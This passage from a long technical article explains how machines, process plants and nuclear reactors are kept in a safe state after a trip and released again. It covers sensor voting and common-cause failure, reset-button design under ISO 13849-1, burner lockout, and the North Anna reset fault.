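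If the sensor also has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being stuck at "clear", requiring five clear readings instead of one does not help catch that fault, because a stuck sensor reads "clear" every time.

| "Clear" readings required in a row | Wrong release within a minute, random errors only | Same, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a stuck sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 0.00002% | 0.1% |
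| 10 | Practically zero | 0.1% |

In the last column, the chance of a wrong release never falls below 0.1%, however many readings the designer requires. With five readings, the stuck sensor accounts for more than 99.9% of the remaining risk. The track circuit near Fort Totten behaved much like a stuck sensor, so taking repeated readings from it over five days would not have helped.

Many real sensor errors last for a while before they clear. According to BEA, an iced-up pitot probe generally misreads for a minute or two. In 2010 EASA told crews not to reconnect the autopilot after such an event until the airspeeds had been "consistent with flight" for 30 seconds, because the aircraft might otherwise pitch up or down sharply. Thirty seconds is long enough to screen out a flickering reading, but a steady wrong value could outlast it. Checking that the airspeeds are consistent with flight probably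 gives more protection than the wait, since a pilot can compare them with the aircraft's pitch and engine thrust, which don't depend on the probes.

### Three sensors and a vote

With two-out-of-three voting, a controller acts on a reading only if at least two of three sensors agree. This prevents a single stuck sensor from releasing the machine with a false "clear" or holding it forever with a false "hazard".

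If each sensor is wrong with probability *q*, independently of the others, the vote is wrong when exactly two sensors fail or all three do:

3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³.

For sensors with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being stuck, that is about three in a million, more than 300 times better than a single sensor.

The word "independently" is again the weak point. Engineers allow for common-cause failures with the beta factor, *β*, which is the share of a sensor's failures that strike all the sensors together. The chance of a wrong vote then becomes roughly

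*βq* + 3[(1 − *β*)*q*]².

If *β* is 5%, the first term is 50 in a million and the second is about 2.7 in a million. The vote is wrong about one time in 19,000, and common causes account for about 95% of those errors. Adding a fourth or fifth sensor of the same kind would barely change the result, because it would shrink only the second term. Halving *β* would nearly halve the risk.

A designer can also require more agreement for leaving a safe state than for entering it, for example by requiring all three sensors to read "clear". This nearly eliminates the second term but leaves *βq* unchanged. One sensor stuck at "hazard" will then keep the machine stopped until somebody repairs the sensor, which may be acceptable for a press but would not suit a ventilation system.

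The A330 has three airspeed measurements, and its flight-control computers normally use the middle one. If one reading strays too far from the other two, the computers reject it and average the rest. If those two then disagree, the computers reject both and fall back on a simpler mode with fewer protections. This handles a single bad probe well. But if ice lowers two readings by about the same amount, the healthy probe looks faulty. The computers therefore also react when the accepted airspeed falls by more than 30 knots in one second. BEA describes this kind of monitoring as a way to detect when several probes are blocked at once. This check is useful because it compares the readings with how an aircraft can move instead of with one another.

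On Air France 447, the computers detected that the speeds were wrong, and the autopilot disconnected. Voting gave less protection for the 60-knot cutoff, because all three readings could fall below it together in the stall. A *β* estimated from ordinary failures, such as worn parts and loose wires, might be quite low even though almost any sensor of that type would misread in a deep stall. The relevant *β* for leaving a safe state is the one that applies while the hazard is present, and engineers may have little data on it.

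The Washington signaling equipment also had a shared weakness. After the accident, the transit authority used a new test and found stray pulses in the transmitters of 208 track circuits. In 82 of these the pulses had also reached the receiver, and in eight they were strong enough to need correcting. Three circuits of this design voting from the same rack would have provided much less than three independent checks.

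### What a second "clear" is worth

The calculations so far give the chance that a controller releases the machine if the hazard remains. A person deciding whether to press the reset needs the chance that the hazard remains given that the sensor reads "clear". Bayes' rule converts the first probability into the second.

Take 1,000 trips after which there is a 10% chance that the hazard is still present, and a sensor that is wrong 5% of the time in both directions. The hazard remains in 100 cases, and the sensor wrongly reads "clear" in 5 of them. It has gone in 900 cases, and the sensor correctly reads "clear" in 855. So 5 of the 860 "clear" readings are wrong:

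5 / 860 ≈ 0.6%.

A second sensor with the same error rates, if it is independent, also misses 5% of the 5 cases that the first one missed, which leaves 0.25. It reads "clear" in 95% of the 855 harmless cases, which leaves about 812. The chance that the hazard remains after two "clear" readings is then

0.25 / 812.5 ≈ 0.03%.

The release threshold in the previous section was about 0.1% for a machine whose wrong release is a thousand times as bad as a needless hold. Meeting that threshold takes two independent "clear" readings.

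But the second sensor may share some of the first one's weaknesses. If it misses half of the hazards that the first one misses, it catches only 2.5 of the 5 missed cases, and the chance that the hazard remains when both sensors read "clear" is about 0.3%. The machine should still stay off, even though each sensor is 95% accurate.

The same arithmetic shows how independent the second sensor must be. The risk falls below 0.1% only if the second sensor has less than about a 16% chance of missing a hazard that the first has missed. Its overall accuracy is a poor guide to that chance, so a less accurate sensor that works on a different principle can reduce the risk more than another copy of a very good one.

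### When most trips are false

The errors considered so far let a machine go too early. False positives also matter, because they affect how people treat the gate.

Suppose a real hazard arises on one day in 1,000, and a detector gives the wrong result on 5% of days, whether or not a hazard is present. Over 10,000 days, the detector catches nine or ten of the 10 real hazards, but it also produces about 500 false trips on the other 9,990 days. Roughly 98% of trips are spurious, even though the detector is right 95% of the time. Because the base rate of hazards is so low, false trips on 5% of the safe days outnumber all the real hazards.

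This means the plant has about 18 false trips a year and a genuine one roughly every three years. After each false trip, someone has to walk over, find nothing, and press the reset. A manager will reasonably ask why the machine can't reset itself.

The manager's argument has some merit. With these numbers, the chance that a hazard is present just after a trip is only about 2%, and one independent "clear" reading would reduce it to about 0.1%, the release threshold used above. But that reading would normally come from the detector that caused the trip, so it wouldn't be independent. A long run of harmless resets is also weak evidence that automatic reset is safe, because harmful resets would be rare whether or not the reset is automatic.

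Reducing the false trips is usually a better answer. If three such detectors vote two out of three, and their errors are independent, the false trips fall from about 18 a year to fewer than three. About one trip in eight is then genuine, and the person who goes to look has more reason to look carefully. (The section on the people at the gate takes up measured alarm fatigue.)

The Washington Metro handled its false alarms differently. Its control room received about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week, some 5,000 for sections that appeared occupied when they were empty and 3,000 for sections that appeared vacant when the computer had predicted a train. The transit authority had classed these alarms as minor because there were so many. If no controller acknowledged a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the computer acknowledged and deleted it. The display also showed more than 1,000 "ghost trains"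 a week because of faulty readings. To remove them, the software deleted any train whose occupancy readings had disappeared for 30 seconds, and it did so without raising an alarm.

This made the screens usable, but a real train on a faulty circuit could also disappear from them. The circuit near Fort Totten had been failing for five days, and its failures would have produced alarms that canceled themselves. The NTSB concluded that the controllers could not have been expected to know about the coming collision or to warn either operator. About 100 of the system's 3,000 track circuits accounted for most of the alarms, so repairing those first would have left the controllers with far fewer alarms and made the remaining ones worth investigating.

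False alarms had a similar effect in aviation. BEA studied 17 earlier events with conditions like those on Air France 447 and found that many crews who heard the stall warning tended to regard it as inconsistent with the situation. They were often right that nothing serious was happening, because turbulence can briefly set off the warning when the aircraft is in little danger. The 60-knot cutoff, too, was there largely to prevent false warnings, so in both accidents a measure meant to suppress false alarms also suppressed a true one.

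### Could better sensors replace the person?

In some cases, sensors alone could establish that the danger is over. The arithmetic does not require the second, independent piece of evidence to come from a person. But a designer who wants to remove the person has to show that the sensors are independent of each other in the situation where the controller would rely on them, which is harder than showing that each one is accurate.

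To be 95% confident that *c* is below the required 16%, a designer would need to see the second sensor catch 17 hazards that the first had missed, without a failure. If the first sensor misses 5% of hazards, 17 misses would require about 340 real hazards. In the plant with one hazard every 1,000 days, that would take more than 900 years.

Designers therefore have to stage the hazard, and the details of the test matter. Near Fort Totten, investigators imitated a train by connecting the rails with a low-resistance link. The faulty circuit detected the link reliably at the transmitter end, intermittently at the receiver end, and not at all in the middle. A technician who tested only the transmitter end would have passed the circuit. The transit authority had developed a better test after two near-collisions in 2005 near Rosslyn station, where a track circuit had also failed to detect stopped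 trains, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about it.

Besides testing, a designer can trace what the sensors have in common. They might share a power supply, a rack, a piece of software, or a maintenance crew that calibrates them all on the same afternoon. They might also share an assumption, such as that measured airspeed never falls below 60 knots in flight. Assumptions are the hardest to find because they don't appear on a wiring diagram.

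The same standard applies to a person. Suppose a controller in the operations center had needed to approve train 112's restart. The controller would have looked at a screen fed by the same track circuits that the automatic system used, seen no train where train 214 was standing, and probably approved the restart. This human confirmation gate would have relied on almost no independent evidence. A radio call to the operator of train 214 would have been far better, since he knew his train wasn't moving.

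Making such a call every time trains bunch up at rush hour would be impractical, and better sensing is probably the right answer here. The NTSB urged the transit authority to analyze the track data in real time and raise an automatic alert when a train disappears from it. It also recommended permanently removing the type of track-circuit module that had failed.

Trains on a fixed line are a favorable case for sensors, because a computer can count the trains and work out where each can go next. It is much harder to list in advance everything that might be wrong inside a robot cell or a furnace after an unexplained automatic shutdown. A person sent to look can notice signs of a problem that no sensor was installed to detect, such as a smell of gas, a bent bracket, or a colleague's jacket hanging on the fence.

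## How is a reset control built so that it cannot release a machine by accident?

A person who has checked a machine usually confirms this by pressing a reset button. The controller receives only a voltage on a wire, and a jammed button, a damaged cable or an accidental bump can produce the same voltage and so give a false "clear".

### What the standard requires

The manual reset clause of the machine-safety standard ISO 13849-1 has six main requirements. Each one prevents a different kind of accident.

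| Requirement in the older editions | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| The reset has its own hand-operated device, within the safety-related part of the controls | An operator clears a message on a shared button and releases the machine |
| The action is deliberate | Someone leans on the button |
| The reset works only if every safety function and safeguard works | The machine runs again with a dead light curtain |
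| The reset causes no motion or hazard by itself | The machine moves while the person at the button is still looking around |
| The reset lets the controls accept a separate start command | One press both confirms that the area is safe and starts the machine |
| The controller accepts the reset when the person lets go of the button | A jammed button counts as a reset |

The 2023 edition moved the clause from 5.2.2 to 5.2.2.3, according to a comparison by IBF, a machine-safety company. *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), an overview from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, describes the reset requirements as largely familiar, but the requirement in the last row has changed. The standard now calls for a "monitored signal change", which can come from pressing or releasing the button. Designers must also specify the conditions that permit a restart for each safety function.

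### From a press to a reset signal

Controllers reset the machine when the signal from the reset button changes. The simplest circuit would instead reset it whenever there is voltage on the wire. An operator could then tape the button down, and the machine would release itself as soon as the trigger cleared, as if it had no latch.

PLCnext's *Additional signal sequence diagrams* shows how this works in a ready-made piece of safety software for industrial controllers. With its strictest settings, the sequence is:

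1. The machine is stopped and ready to reset, and the button's signal is low.
2. The operator presses the button. The signal goes high and starts two timers, one for the shortest acceptable press and one for the longest.
3. The operator lets go, and the signal goes low again.
4. If the press was neither too short nor too long, the software sends a reset pulse that lasts one cycle of the controller. Otherwise it reports an error and sends nothing.

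Because the pulse is so short, it is over long before the next trip and cannot cancel it.

Suppose the control accepts only presses lasting between 0.1 and 3 seconds. It rejects a 2-millisecond spike of electrical interference as too short and a forearm resting on the button for ten seconds as too long. But it accepts a half-second knock from a passing cart, because timing can't distinguish that from a deliberate press. Designers may therefore also recess the button, put a collar around it, or use a key switch. The separate start command also helps, because after an accidental reset the machine doesn't move until someone starts it.

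### Pressing or letting go?

Engineers disagreed for years about which change in the signal should trigger a reset. EN 954-1 called for the reset to happen when the person pressed the button (the rising edge of the signal), but its successor, ISO 13849-1, required it to happen when the person let go (the falling edge). This left manufacturers with products that followed the old rule.

Notified bodies, the organizations that test and certify equipment under EU law, accepted those products in 2012. Their decision appears in *Vertical Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2024). The manufacturer had to state in the technical file that the product did not fully comply with the clause.

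*Manuelle Rückstelleinrichtung der Rückstellfunktion nach DIN EN ISO 13849-1* (2015), a sheet from the German insurers' association DGUV, works through the possible faults for both designs. The table gives its results for faults that occur while the machine is waiting for a reset. The last column adds what PLCnext's time limits would change.

| Fault | Reset on pressing | Reset on letting go | Reset on letting go, with time limits |
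|---|---|---|---|
| The button was already jammed down | No reset | No reset, unless the button springs free | No reset if it was down too long |
| The cable shorts to the power supply | Accidental reset | No reset, unless the short ends or the wire breaks | Accidental reset only if the false signal lasts about as long as a normal press |
| The cable breaks while the button is up | No reset | No reset | No reset |
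| Interference causes a brief pulse | Possible accidental reset | Possible accidental reset | No reset if the pulse is too short |

Resetting when the operator lets go of the button has a small advantage, since a short circuit would have to start and then end before it could release the machine. But a designer can largely rule out the short circuit by protecting the cable. DGUV concluded that whether the reset happens on pressing or letting go matters less than whether the controller checks for faults. For example, a controller will detect a jammed button if it first checks, after every trip, that the signal is low. The sheet also calls for filters against interference, which designers can test by exposing the equipment to more interference than it should meet in use.

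The documentation for ABB's controllers also rates the two methods as equal, in a note under the 2015 edition's reset clause, and the 2023 edition accepts both. Products still differ. According to PLCnext's *Reset input*, that input responds to pressing, and a designer who wants a reset on release has to add a separate software block.

DGUV and the notified bodies also disagreed about how reliable the reset itself must be. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by performance level, from a to e, and adding a reset must not make the safeguard less safe. DGUV argued in 2015 that the reset does not necessarily need its own performance level, because it reduces risk only in combination with a safeguard. The notified bodies, at least for products that reset on pressing, wanted manufacturers to show that the reset had an appropriate performance level. Their argument is stronger where someone can stand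 inside the danger zone undetected, because the latch then protects that person and a false reset signal removes that protection.

### Where the button goes

The older text of ISO 13849-1 puts the reset button outside the danger zone, in a safe place with a good view to check that nobody is inside. The button should also be out of reach from inside the zone, so that a worker standing next to the machine cannot reach over the fence and release it.

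In Controls, Drives & Automation's *New guidelines for safer sensor positioning* (2025), Markus Erdorf of the sensor maker Leuze explains that ISO 13855, the standard on positioning safeguards, now requires engineers to calculate how far a reset device must be from the danger zone to be out of reach. Before the 2024 edition, the standard said only that the device must not be accessible from the danger zone, and engineers argued about what that meant.

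A safe position for the reset button can be inconvenient. If the button is 30 meters from where the machine jams and the operator has to use it forty times a shift, that adds 2.4 kilometers of walking, and someone will eventually look for a way to bypass the button. According to DGUV, a new clause in the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires designers to minimize the motivation to defeat safety functions and to consider early on whether people can work with them in practice.

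The operator also needs to know when the machine is waiting for a reset. Light curtains and similar devices have a yellow lamp to show this, and the notified bodies want operators to be able to see it from any position where they normally work. The lamp does not show whether the danger zone is empty.

### Behind the light curtain

A robot cell might have a fence on three sides and a light curtain across the entrance. A technician walks in to free a stuck part, and the robot stops when she breaks the beams. A second later she is past the curtain and the beams are clear again, but she is still in the cell, kneeling behind a metal fixture.

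Even when it works perfectly, a light curtain at the entrance to a robot cell detects people only in the entrance, not inside the cell. If it reset automatically, the robot could start moving as soon as someone entering the cell was past the beams. DGUV therefore lists safeguards that a person can step behind among those that need a manual reset.

A manual reset keeps the robot stopped, but an operator at the outer button who cannot see behind the fixture may think the cell is empty, press the reset, and start the robot while the technician is still back there. The standard calls for a special reset procedure where the operator's view is incomplete.

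Fortress Safety recommends one such procedure, a two-button reset, for large enclosures. The inner button is placed where the technician can see the hidden corner. She breaks the beams again when she walks out after pressing it, so the controller has to allow for one interruption.

A longer time limit for pressing the outer button gives a colleague more time to slip in after the person resetting the machine has left. If she takes six seconds to walk out, a ten-second limit leaves four seconds and a one-minute limit leaves 54. The controller can cancel the reset if the beams break a second time, but it may not detect a colleague who walks in as she walks out.

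Another option is a key that the technician takes from the control panel and carries with her. The reset does not work until she puts it back. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft standard about people who can get completely inside a guarded space, lists "proactive" and "reactive" ways to inhibit a reset. The key is presumably proactive, because it blocks the reset without having to detect anyone. However, a colleague can follow her in without taking his own key. The key therefore depends on the same kind of discipline as the padlocks at Ajin, which nobody hung.

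Sensors inside the cell can compensate for such lapses. According to IBF, the planned standard particularly emphasizes detecting people with scanners, other sensors or cameras, and it also calls for a manual reset. Some baling presses, which workers can reach via the conveyor belt, detect people by the radio tags they wear. The notified bodies want testers to check that the press still detects a tag that is turned around or covered by a body or metal foil. These systems also depend on discipline, because everyone exposed to the danger has to wear a tag.

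All of this assumes that the light curtain detected the technician. Some entrances have only a few widely spaced beams. Erdorf explains that the 2024 edition of ISO 13855 allows at most 400 mm between beams and lowers the maximum height of the bottom beam from 300 mm to 200 mm, so that nobody can crawl under it. The top beam stays at 900 mm. Two beams at 200 and 900 mm would leave a gap of 700 mm, so an entrance now needs at least three. Leuze sells these devices and benefits from the change, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

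### Emergency stops and returning power

On a long production line, the person who releases an emergency stop button may not know who pressed it or why, which is one reason releasing it must not restart the machine. *Requirements for external safety controllers*, from the motor drive maker SEW-Eurodrive, requires wiring that prevents the drive from restarting when someone resets only the emergency stop button or other command device. Someone must also reset the safety circuit by hand.

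Whether a machine stays stopped can depend on its software settings. The emergency stop software for PLCnext controllers has one setting that keeps the machine stopped after someone releases the button, and another that keeps it stopped after the controller powers up. The designer chooses both settings based on a risk analysis and may need to add a separate start command.

A power cut causes a similar problem, because a machine whose switch was left at "on" could start when the electricity returns. ISO 12100, the general standard for safe machine design, rules out such a spontaneous restart if it could create a hazard. A common solution is a self-holding relay. Pressing "start" closes the relay, which then powers its own coil through one of its contacts. When the power fails, the relay opens, and it stays open after the power returns because the coil gets no current until someone presses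 "start" again. Software needs an equivalent, because a controller that has lost power may also have lost its record of the trip.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a draft of the second part of ISO 13849, tells designers to consider unexpected start-up from both stored energy and returning power in each operating mode, including maintenance. For example, compressed air left in a cylinder can move a clamp while the electricity is off. Losing power can also disable a protection. The notified bodies point out that most electric and electronic brakes on woodworking machines do not work without power, so a blade may keep spinning after a power cut.

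### When a machine may restart itself

ISO 13849-1 requires a manual reset only if the risk assessment shows a need for one. According to DGUV's 2015 sheet, a reset can be unnecessary if sensors can detect anyone in the danger zone, if nobody can step behind the safeguard, or if the design keeps people out of the zone. For example, a light curtain may be so close to a small press that a person cannot fit between them, so once the operator has withdrawn both hands and the beams are clear, nobody is in the danger zone.

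The notified bodies apply the same reasoning to industrial trucks that use laser scanners to avoid people in narrow warehouse aisles. Unless the scanner is certain to detect a person anywhere in front of the truck, the truck needs a restart interlock, which holds it until someone releases it. If people are allowed in the aisle, the scanner must also detect someone lying on the floor. Testers simulate this with a cylinder one meter long and 20 centimeters thick. This matters for an automatic restart because the truck may have stopped because someone had just fallen in front of it.

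The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), treats the robot as an incomplete machine. The robot's maker doesn't know where the fence will stand or which corners will be hidden, so it cannot decide where the reset button should go. The integrator, the company that builds the cell, decides that. Part 2 covers the integrator's work and, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, explicitly specifies many more safety functions than the previous edition did. The integrator must also give the buyer a manual for the whole cell, where a worker should expect to find the reset procedure.

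According to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*, the new edition also absorbs ISO/TS 15066, a separate document on robots that share a workspace with people. That document allowed a robot to stand still while a person was in the shared space and resume automatically once the person had left. This automatic exit from a safe state is only as reliable as the sensors that detect whether the person has left.

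### Resetting from another room

A manufacturer's engineer may be able to diagnose a stopped machine over the internet and would often like to reset it that way too. DGUV's overview of the 2023 edition describes a new clause, 5.2.4, that by default requires designers to limit remote access so that it cannot endanger anyone unnoticed in the danger zone.

The engineer no longer has the direct view that the button's position was meant to provide. A camera restores part of that view, but it may have a blind spot or show a frozen picture. The engineer also can't hear a colleague shout from behind the machine.

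A network delay can also separate the check from the reset. Suppose the engineer looks at the camera at 2:00, sees an empty cell and clicks "reset", but the connection stalls. At 2:03 a technician walks in, and the light curtain clears behind her. At 2:05 the delayed "press" and "release" messages arrive half a second apart. They form a valid reset signal, but the engineer's check is five minutes old. A time stamp would let the controller discard the messages, provided its clock agrees with the engineer's.

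It is usually safer for the remote engineer to find the fault and for someone at the machine to check the area and press the reset button. This also limits what an intruder on the network can do, if the safety controller accepts a reset only from the wired button. ISO 13849-1 does not cover IT security, although DGUV notes that the standard warns of possible effects on safety functions.

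## How are process plants and reactors released after a trip?

Nobody can see inside a running furnace or reactor the way a person resetting a press can usually see the whole danger zone. Restarting a furnace or reactor also means operating many valves and pumps in the right order. Many of the rules for these plants therefore cover what happens before and after someone presses the reset button.

The main rule for refineries, chemical plants and similar sites is clause 11.2.7 of IEC 61511-1, under which a tripped process stays in its safe state until a reset, unless the safety requirements specification (the plant's own document on what each trip does) provides otherwise. *Functional safety* (2009), the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of the standard's 2003 text, describes the aim as a system that people can trust to "place and/or maintain the process in a safe state", and clause 11.2.7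 covers maintaining that state.

The clause doesn't specify who performs the reset, where they stand, or how many valves move at once. On the Kenexis podcast, Marszal advises plant owners to describe every reset explicitly in the specification instead of leaving it to equipment vendors or contractors. If the specification doesn't mention resets, the designer has to install a manual one. An oversight may therefore add an unnecessary confirmation gate, which is usually better than leaving out one that is needed.

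### Bringing back a fired heater

Suppose the fired heater from the earlier example has tripped on high fuel-gas pressure. Two shutoff valves in a row have closed, and a small bleed valve has opened to vent leftover gas. Based on the Kenexis account, the return to service goes roughly like this:

1. The operators find out whether the pressure really was high, and why.
2. They confirm that all the fuel valves are shut.
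3. They purge the firebox with air or steam for a set time.
4. They bring fuel gas up to the shutoff valves and check that its pressure is above the low-pressure trip limit, since the heater would otherwise trip again.
5. Someone resets the valves. The bleed valve closes and the shutoff valves open.
6. Someone opens the burner valve, lights the burner, and makes sure that it stays lit.

On many heaters, the operator only has to press "start", and the controller works through the sequence from the valve check to the flame. People still do the diagnosis in the first step.

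The purge has to run for its full time. If air mixes perfectly with the gas in the firebox, the gas concentration after *n* complete changes of air is

*C* = *C*₀*e*⁻ⁿ.

Suppose the firebox starts with 20% natural gas. Natural gas burns in air at concentrations of roughly 5% to 15%, so this mixture is too rich to ignite. One change of air lowers the concentration to 7.4%, which is explosive, and four changes lower it to below 0.4%. Cutting the purge short to save time could therefore leave the firebox more dangerous than before.

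Confirming that the valves are shut can also go wrong. If a red lamp means "open", an unlit lamp might mean that the valve is shut or that the bulb has burned out. Marszal suggests adding a button to test the lamp, or using two lamps so that one is always lit. An operator who has changed industries could also misread the colors on a working panel. In oil and gas plants, a green light on a pump usually means that it is running normally, while people from the power industry may expect red to mean that a device is energized.

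Kenexis recommends against using a single reset for a whole heater, which would be simple but could open ten valves at once. A common design has a separate reset for each valve or pump. After a runaway reaction, for example, the operators might first close the valve that relieved the pressure in the reactor vessel, then restore flow through the vessel, and only then relight the heater that warms the feed. Separate resets let them check each step before starting the next. They also give operators more chances to do the steps in the wrong order, so the controller still needs interlocks that block dangerous sequences.

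### At the valve or from the control room?

Most plants put the reset on a screen in the control room. The alternative is a hand latch at the valve. A small electrically operated valve, called a solenoid valve, usually controls the shutoff valve's air supply. Some solenoid valves have a handle that drops during a trip, and the shutoff valve cannot reopen until someone walks out and lifts the handle.

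| Where the reset is | What the person can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On a control-room screen | Instrument readings and perhaps camera pictures | The readings may share the fault that caused the trip |
| On a control-room panel | The same | A plant with many valves needs many switches |
| On the valve | The equipment itself, at close range | The person is near the hazard, and something may hold the latch up |

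The hand latch needs no programming, and it makes someone go and look at the equipment, but that person may be walking toward a leak. According to Kenexis, companies pushed hard to move staff away from the equipment after the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. Some control rooms are now half a mile or more from the plant. A board operator at that distance is safer but has less independent evidence of the equipment's condition, and can restart equipment that has burst, as controllers did with an oil pipeline near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010.

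People also defeat hand latches. Marszal describes workers who hooked a wire coat hanger over a pipe and bent the other end under the handle, so that the handle could never drop and the valve could not latch shut. This can also happen by accident. At a chemical plant in Ohio, an ice storm coated the latches and froze them all in the raised position. The storm also brought down the power lines, so the pumps stopped while the fired heaters kept burning. The safety system had backup power and sent the shutdown commands, but the shutoff valves didn't move. The operators reached a safe state using the ordinary control valves, and the company then began removing all the latches.

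This is an anecdote about an unnamed plant, but it clearly illustrates a common-cause failure. A second shutoff valve doesn't help if ice freezes both latches, and the same storm created the emergency that required the valves to close. The latches were meant to keep valves closed after a trip, but they prevented the valves from closing at all. A reset should never be able to block a trip. The brief electronic pulse described in the previous section avoids this problem.

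Refineries often split the release of a pump between two people. The board operator resets the safety logic from the control room, which doesn't start the pump. A field operator then walks to the pump and presses the start button. According to the Kenexis podcast, refineries typically run for four to seven years between shutdowns, so automating a start that happens once every few years isn't worth the trouble. Starting the pump by hand also means that somebody is standing next to it when it starts.

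### Restarting a pump that needs flow to run

A low-flow trip that also stops the pump can prevent the pump from restarting. Someone could switch off the trip by hand, start the pump, and switch the trip back on. But if they forgot the last step, the heater might lack that protection until the next test or shutdown, possibly for years.

The usual solution is a timed bypass, which Kenexis calls "auto bypass auto rearm". With illustrative times, it works like this:

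1. The trip sends the pump a stop signal that lasts 30 seconds instead of staying on.
2. When the signal ends, the pump is able to start but stays off until an operator presses the start button.
3. The button starts a timer. If the flow isn't normal within 20 seconds, the controller stops the pump again.
4. Once the flow has been normal for 10 seconds, the low-flow trip comes back into force.

The pump's stop signal resets itself here, but the pump stays off until someone presses the start button, so the human confirmation gate has moved to that button. If the heater's fuel valves have their own reset, they can stay shut the whole time.

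The timer limits the length of each attempt but not the number of attempts. An operator who presses the button five times could run a dry pump for 100 seconds. The same problem is more dangerous with burners.

### Burner lockout

When a gas burner starts, its controller opens the gas valve and tries to light the flame. If the flame detector doesn't detect a flame within a few seconds, the controller shuts off the gas and goes into lockout, which normally ends only when someone resets it. A "nonvolatile" lockout survives a power cut, while a "volatile" one clears when the power goes off and comes back. Switching the circuit breaker off and on therefore has the same effect on a volatile lockout as pressing the reset.

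Each failed ignition attempt puts unburned gas into the firebox. Suppose a small boiler has a one-cubic-meter firebox and admits two liters of gas a second for five seconds on each attempt, adding 10 liters, or about 1% of the volume. Five attempts without a purge would bring the average concentration to around 5%, where natural gas becomes flammable. A pocket near the burner could become flammable sooner. The next spark might then ignite all the gas that has built up.

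A purge before every attempt removes most of the gas, provided that the fan is working and nothing blocks the flue. But a burner that has failed to light four times probably has a fault that a fifth attempt won't fix. Many controllers therefore limit how many resets they accept within a given period, and somebody has to go to the boiler once that limit is reached. The limit is especially useful for remote resets, because someone using an app cannot smell gas or hear that the fan has stopped.

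### Finishing the action and returning to normal

When a nuclear reactor trips, control rods enter the core within seconds and stop the chain reaction. The fuel keeps producing heat as its radioactive products decay, so it needs cooling long afterward. Releasing a safety action may therefore be dangerous if it stops a cooling pump, even though the reactor stays shut down.

IEEE 603 is the US standard for these protections. In *Codes and Standards* (1999), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made the 1991 edition mandatory for new plants and voluntary for existing ones. Clause 5.2 requires a protective action to run to completion once it has started. In *Appendix 7.1-C Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007), the NRC tells reviewers to look for "seal-in" features, the nuclear term for latches, that ensure this. A momentary signal is then enough to close a valve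 fully, even if the reading returns to normal partway through.

The standard also requires deliberate operator action to return the system to normal. Heil explained that this return is different from ending a protective action. For example, an emergency pump might fill a tank, stop automatically when it is full, and start again when the level drops. While the pump is stopped, the emergency system still controls it. The system returns to normal when an operator switches the pump back to the ordinary controls.

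Under clause 4.10, designers must identify in advance the plant conditions that allow this return. In a 2025 evaluation of a small NuScale reactor, NRC staff accepted a design that limits what operators can do after a trip. They can reposition equipment through the ordinary control system only when plant procedures allow it, they have turned on a special enabling switch, and no automatic or manual safety signal is present. The equipment enforces the last two conditions, but operators must rely on the procedures to decide whether repositioning is appropriate.

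Operators have no part in removing "operating bypasses", which switch off a protection in conditions where it would get in the way, such as during startup. According to the NRC guidance, the system must remove such a bypass automatically. The reasoning is much the same as for the heater's timed bypass: people should decide when to give up a protection, and the plant shouldn't depend on their memory to get it back. (Restarting the reactor itself takes a further review, which NRC's *Issue 75* connects to events at the Salem plant.)

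### The reset buttons at North Anna

On November 7, 1979, the Virginia Electric and Power Company reported a problem at Unit 1 of its North Anna plant. The unit's safety injection system, which pumps water into the reactor in an emergency, had started. When operators later pressed the system's reset buttons, some ventilation dampers moved from their emergency positions back to their normal positions, although no one had commanded them to move.

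The company and Stone & Webster, the engineering firm that designed the plant, then looked for similar circuits and found more. Some were connected to a second emergency signal to reduce pressure in the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. NRC's *Bulletin 80-06* (1980) lists what the two resets could do.

| Equipment | Reset | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dampers that isolate the control room's ventilation | Safety injection | They open |
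| Valves on the exhaust line from the condenser's air ejector, after a high-radiation alarm | Safety injection | They reopen |
| Dampers that send air from the safeguards area through filters | Containment pressure | Air bypasses the filters |
| Fans of the containment coolers | Containment pressure | They restart |
| Service-water valves to the containment, if that water was in use for cooling beforehand | Containment pressure | They reopen |
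| Pumps for the recirculation spray | Containment pressure | They never start if the reset comes too early |
| Pumps that sample service water for radiation | Containment pressure | They never start if the reset comes too early |

In the first five cases, the reset undid an emergency action. The equipment apparently followed the emergency signal directly, so it returned to normal when the signal ended. The latch held the signal but not the damper. This breaks the machine-safety rule that a reset must not move anything by itself.

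The last two cases are harder to notice because nothing moves. The spray pumps were due to start about three minutes after the emergency signal. If an operator pressed the reset during that time, the timer never sent the start command and the pumps stayed off. An operator who checked them a minute after the reset would have had no reason to worry, since they weren't due to run yet. A seal-in should prevent this, and the 2007 guidance allows it to include a time delay where the safety function needs one.

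An operator may have good reason to press these buttons during an accident, because resetting the overall signal can be the only way to regain control of individual pumps and valves. Whoever pressed the button at North Anna may have wanted only to operate a pump, but the reset also took the dampers out of emergency mode.

Stone & Webster was the architect-engineer for both Surry Unit 1 and Beaver Valley, which had similar designs. The same design practice had thus led to the same fault at several plants. Stone & Webster and the Virginia company prepared changes that would keep all the affected equipment in its emergency mode after a reset, and NRC accepted the changes.

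The regulator had already reviewed some reset circuits at other reactors, in certain cases using only logic diagrams and procedures. A logic diagram shows what should happen, but it may not match the installed wiring. The bulletin therefore required the owners of every operating power reactor in the country to check the detailed electrical schematics for all systems with safety functions. They then had to test the installed equipment by removing or resetting the emergency signals and demonstrating that everything stayed in its emergency mode. They had 90 days to report the results in writing, under oath, with a list of every device that left its emergency mode and a schedule for fixing them.

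The test is more convincing than the schematic, which can also be out of date, and it takes little effort compared with what it can reveal. Under the 2007 guidance, reviewers still look for seal-ins in functional and logic diagrams. That is reasonable for a plant that hasn't been built, but it would be a mistake to treat the review as evidence about the finished plant.

### When emergency equipment has to restart itself

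Emergency pumps and generators have their own trips. For example, a diesel generator stops if its cooling water gets too hot, which protects the engine. During an accident, however, this trip can endanger the plant, because the reactor may depend on the generator.

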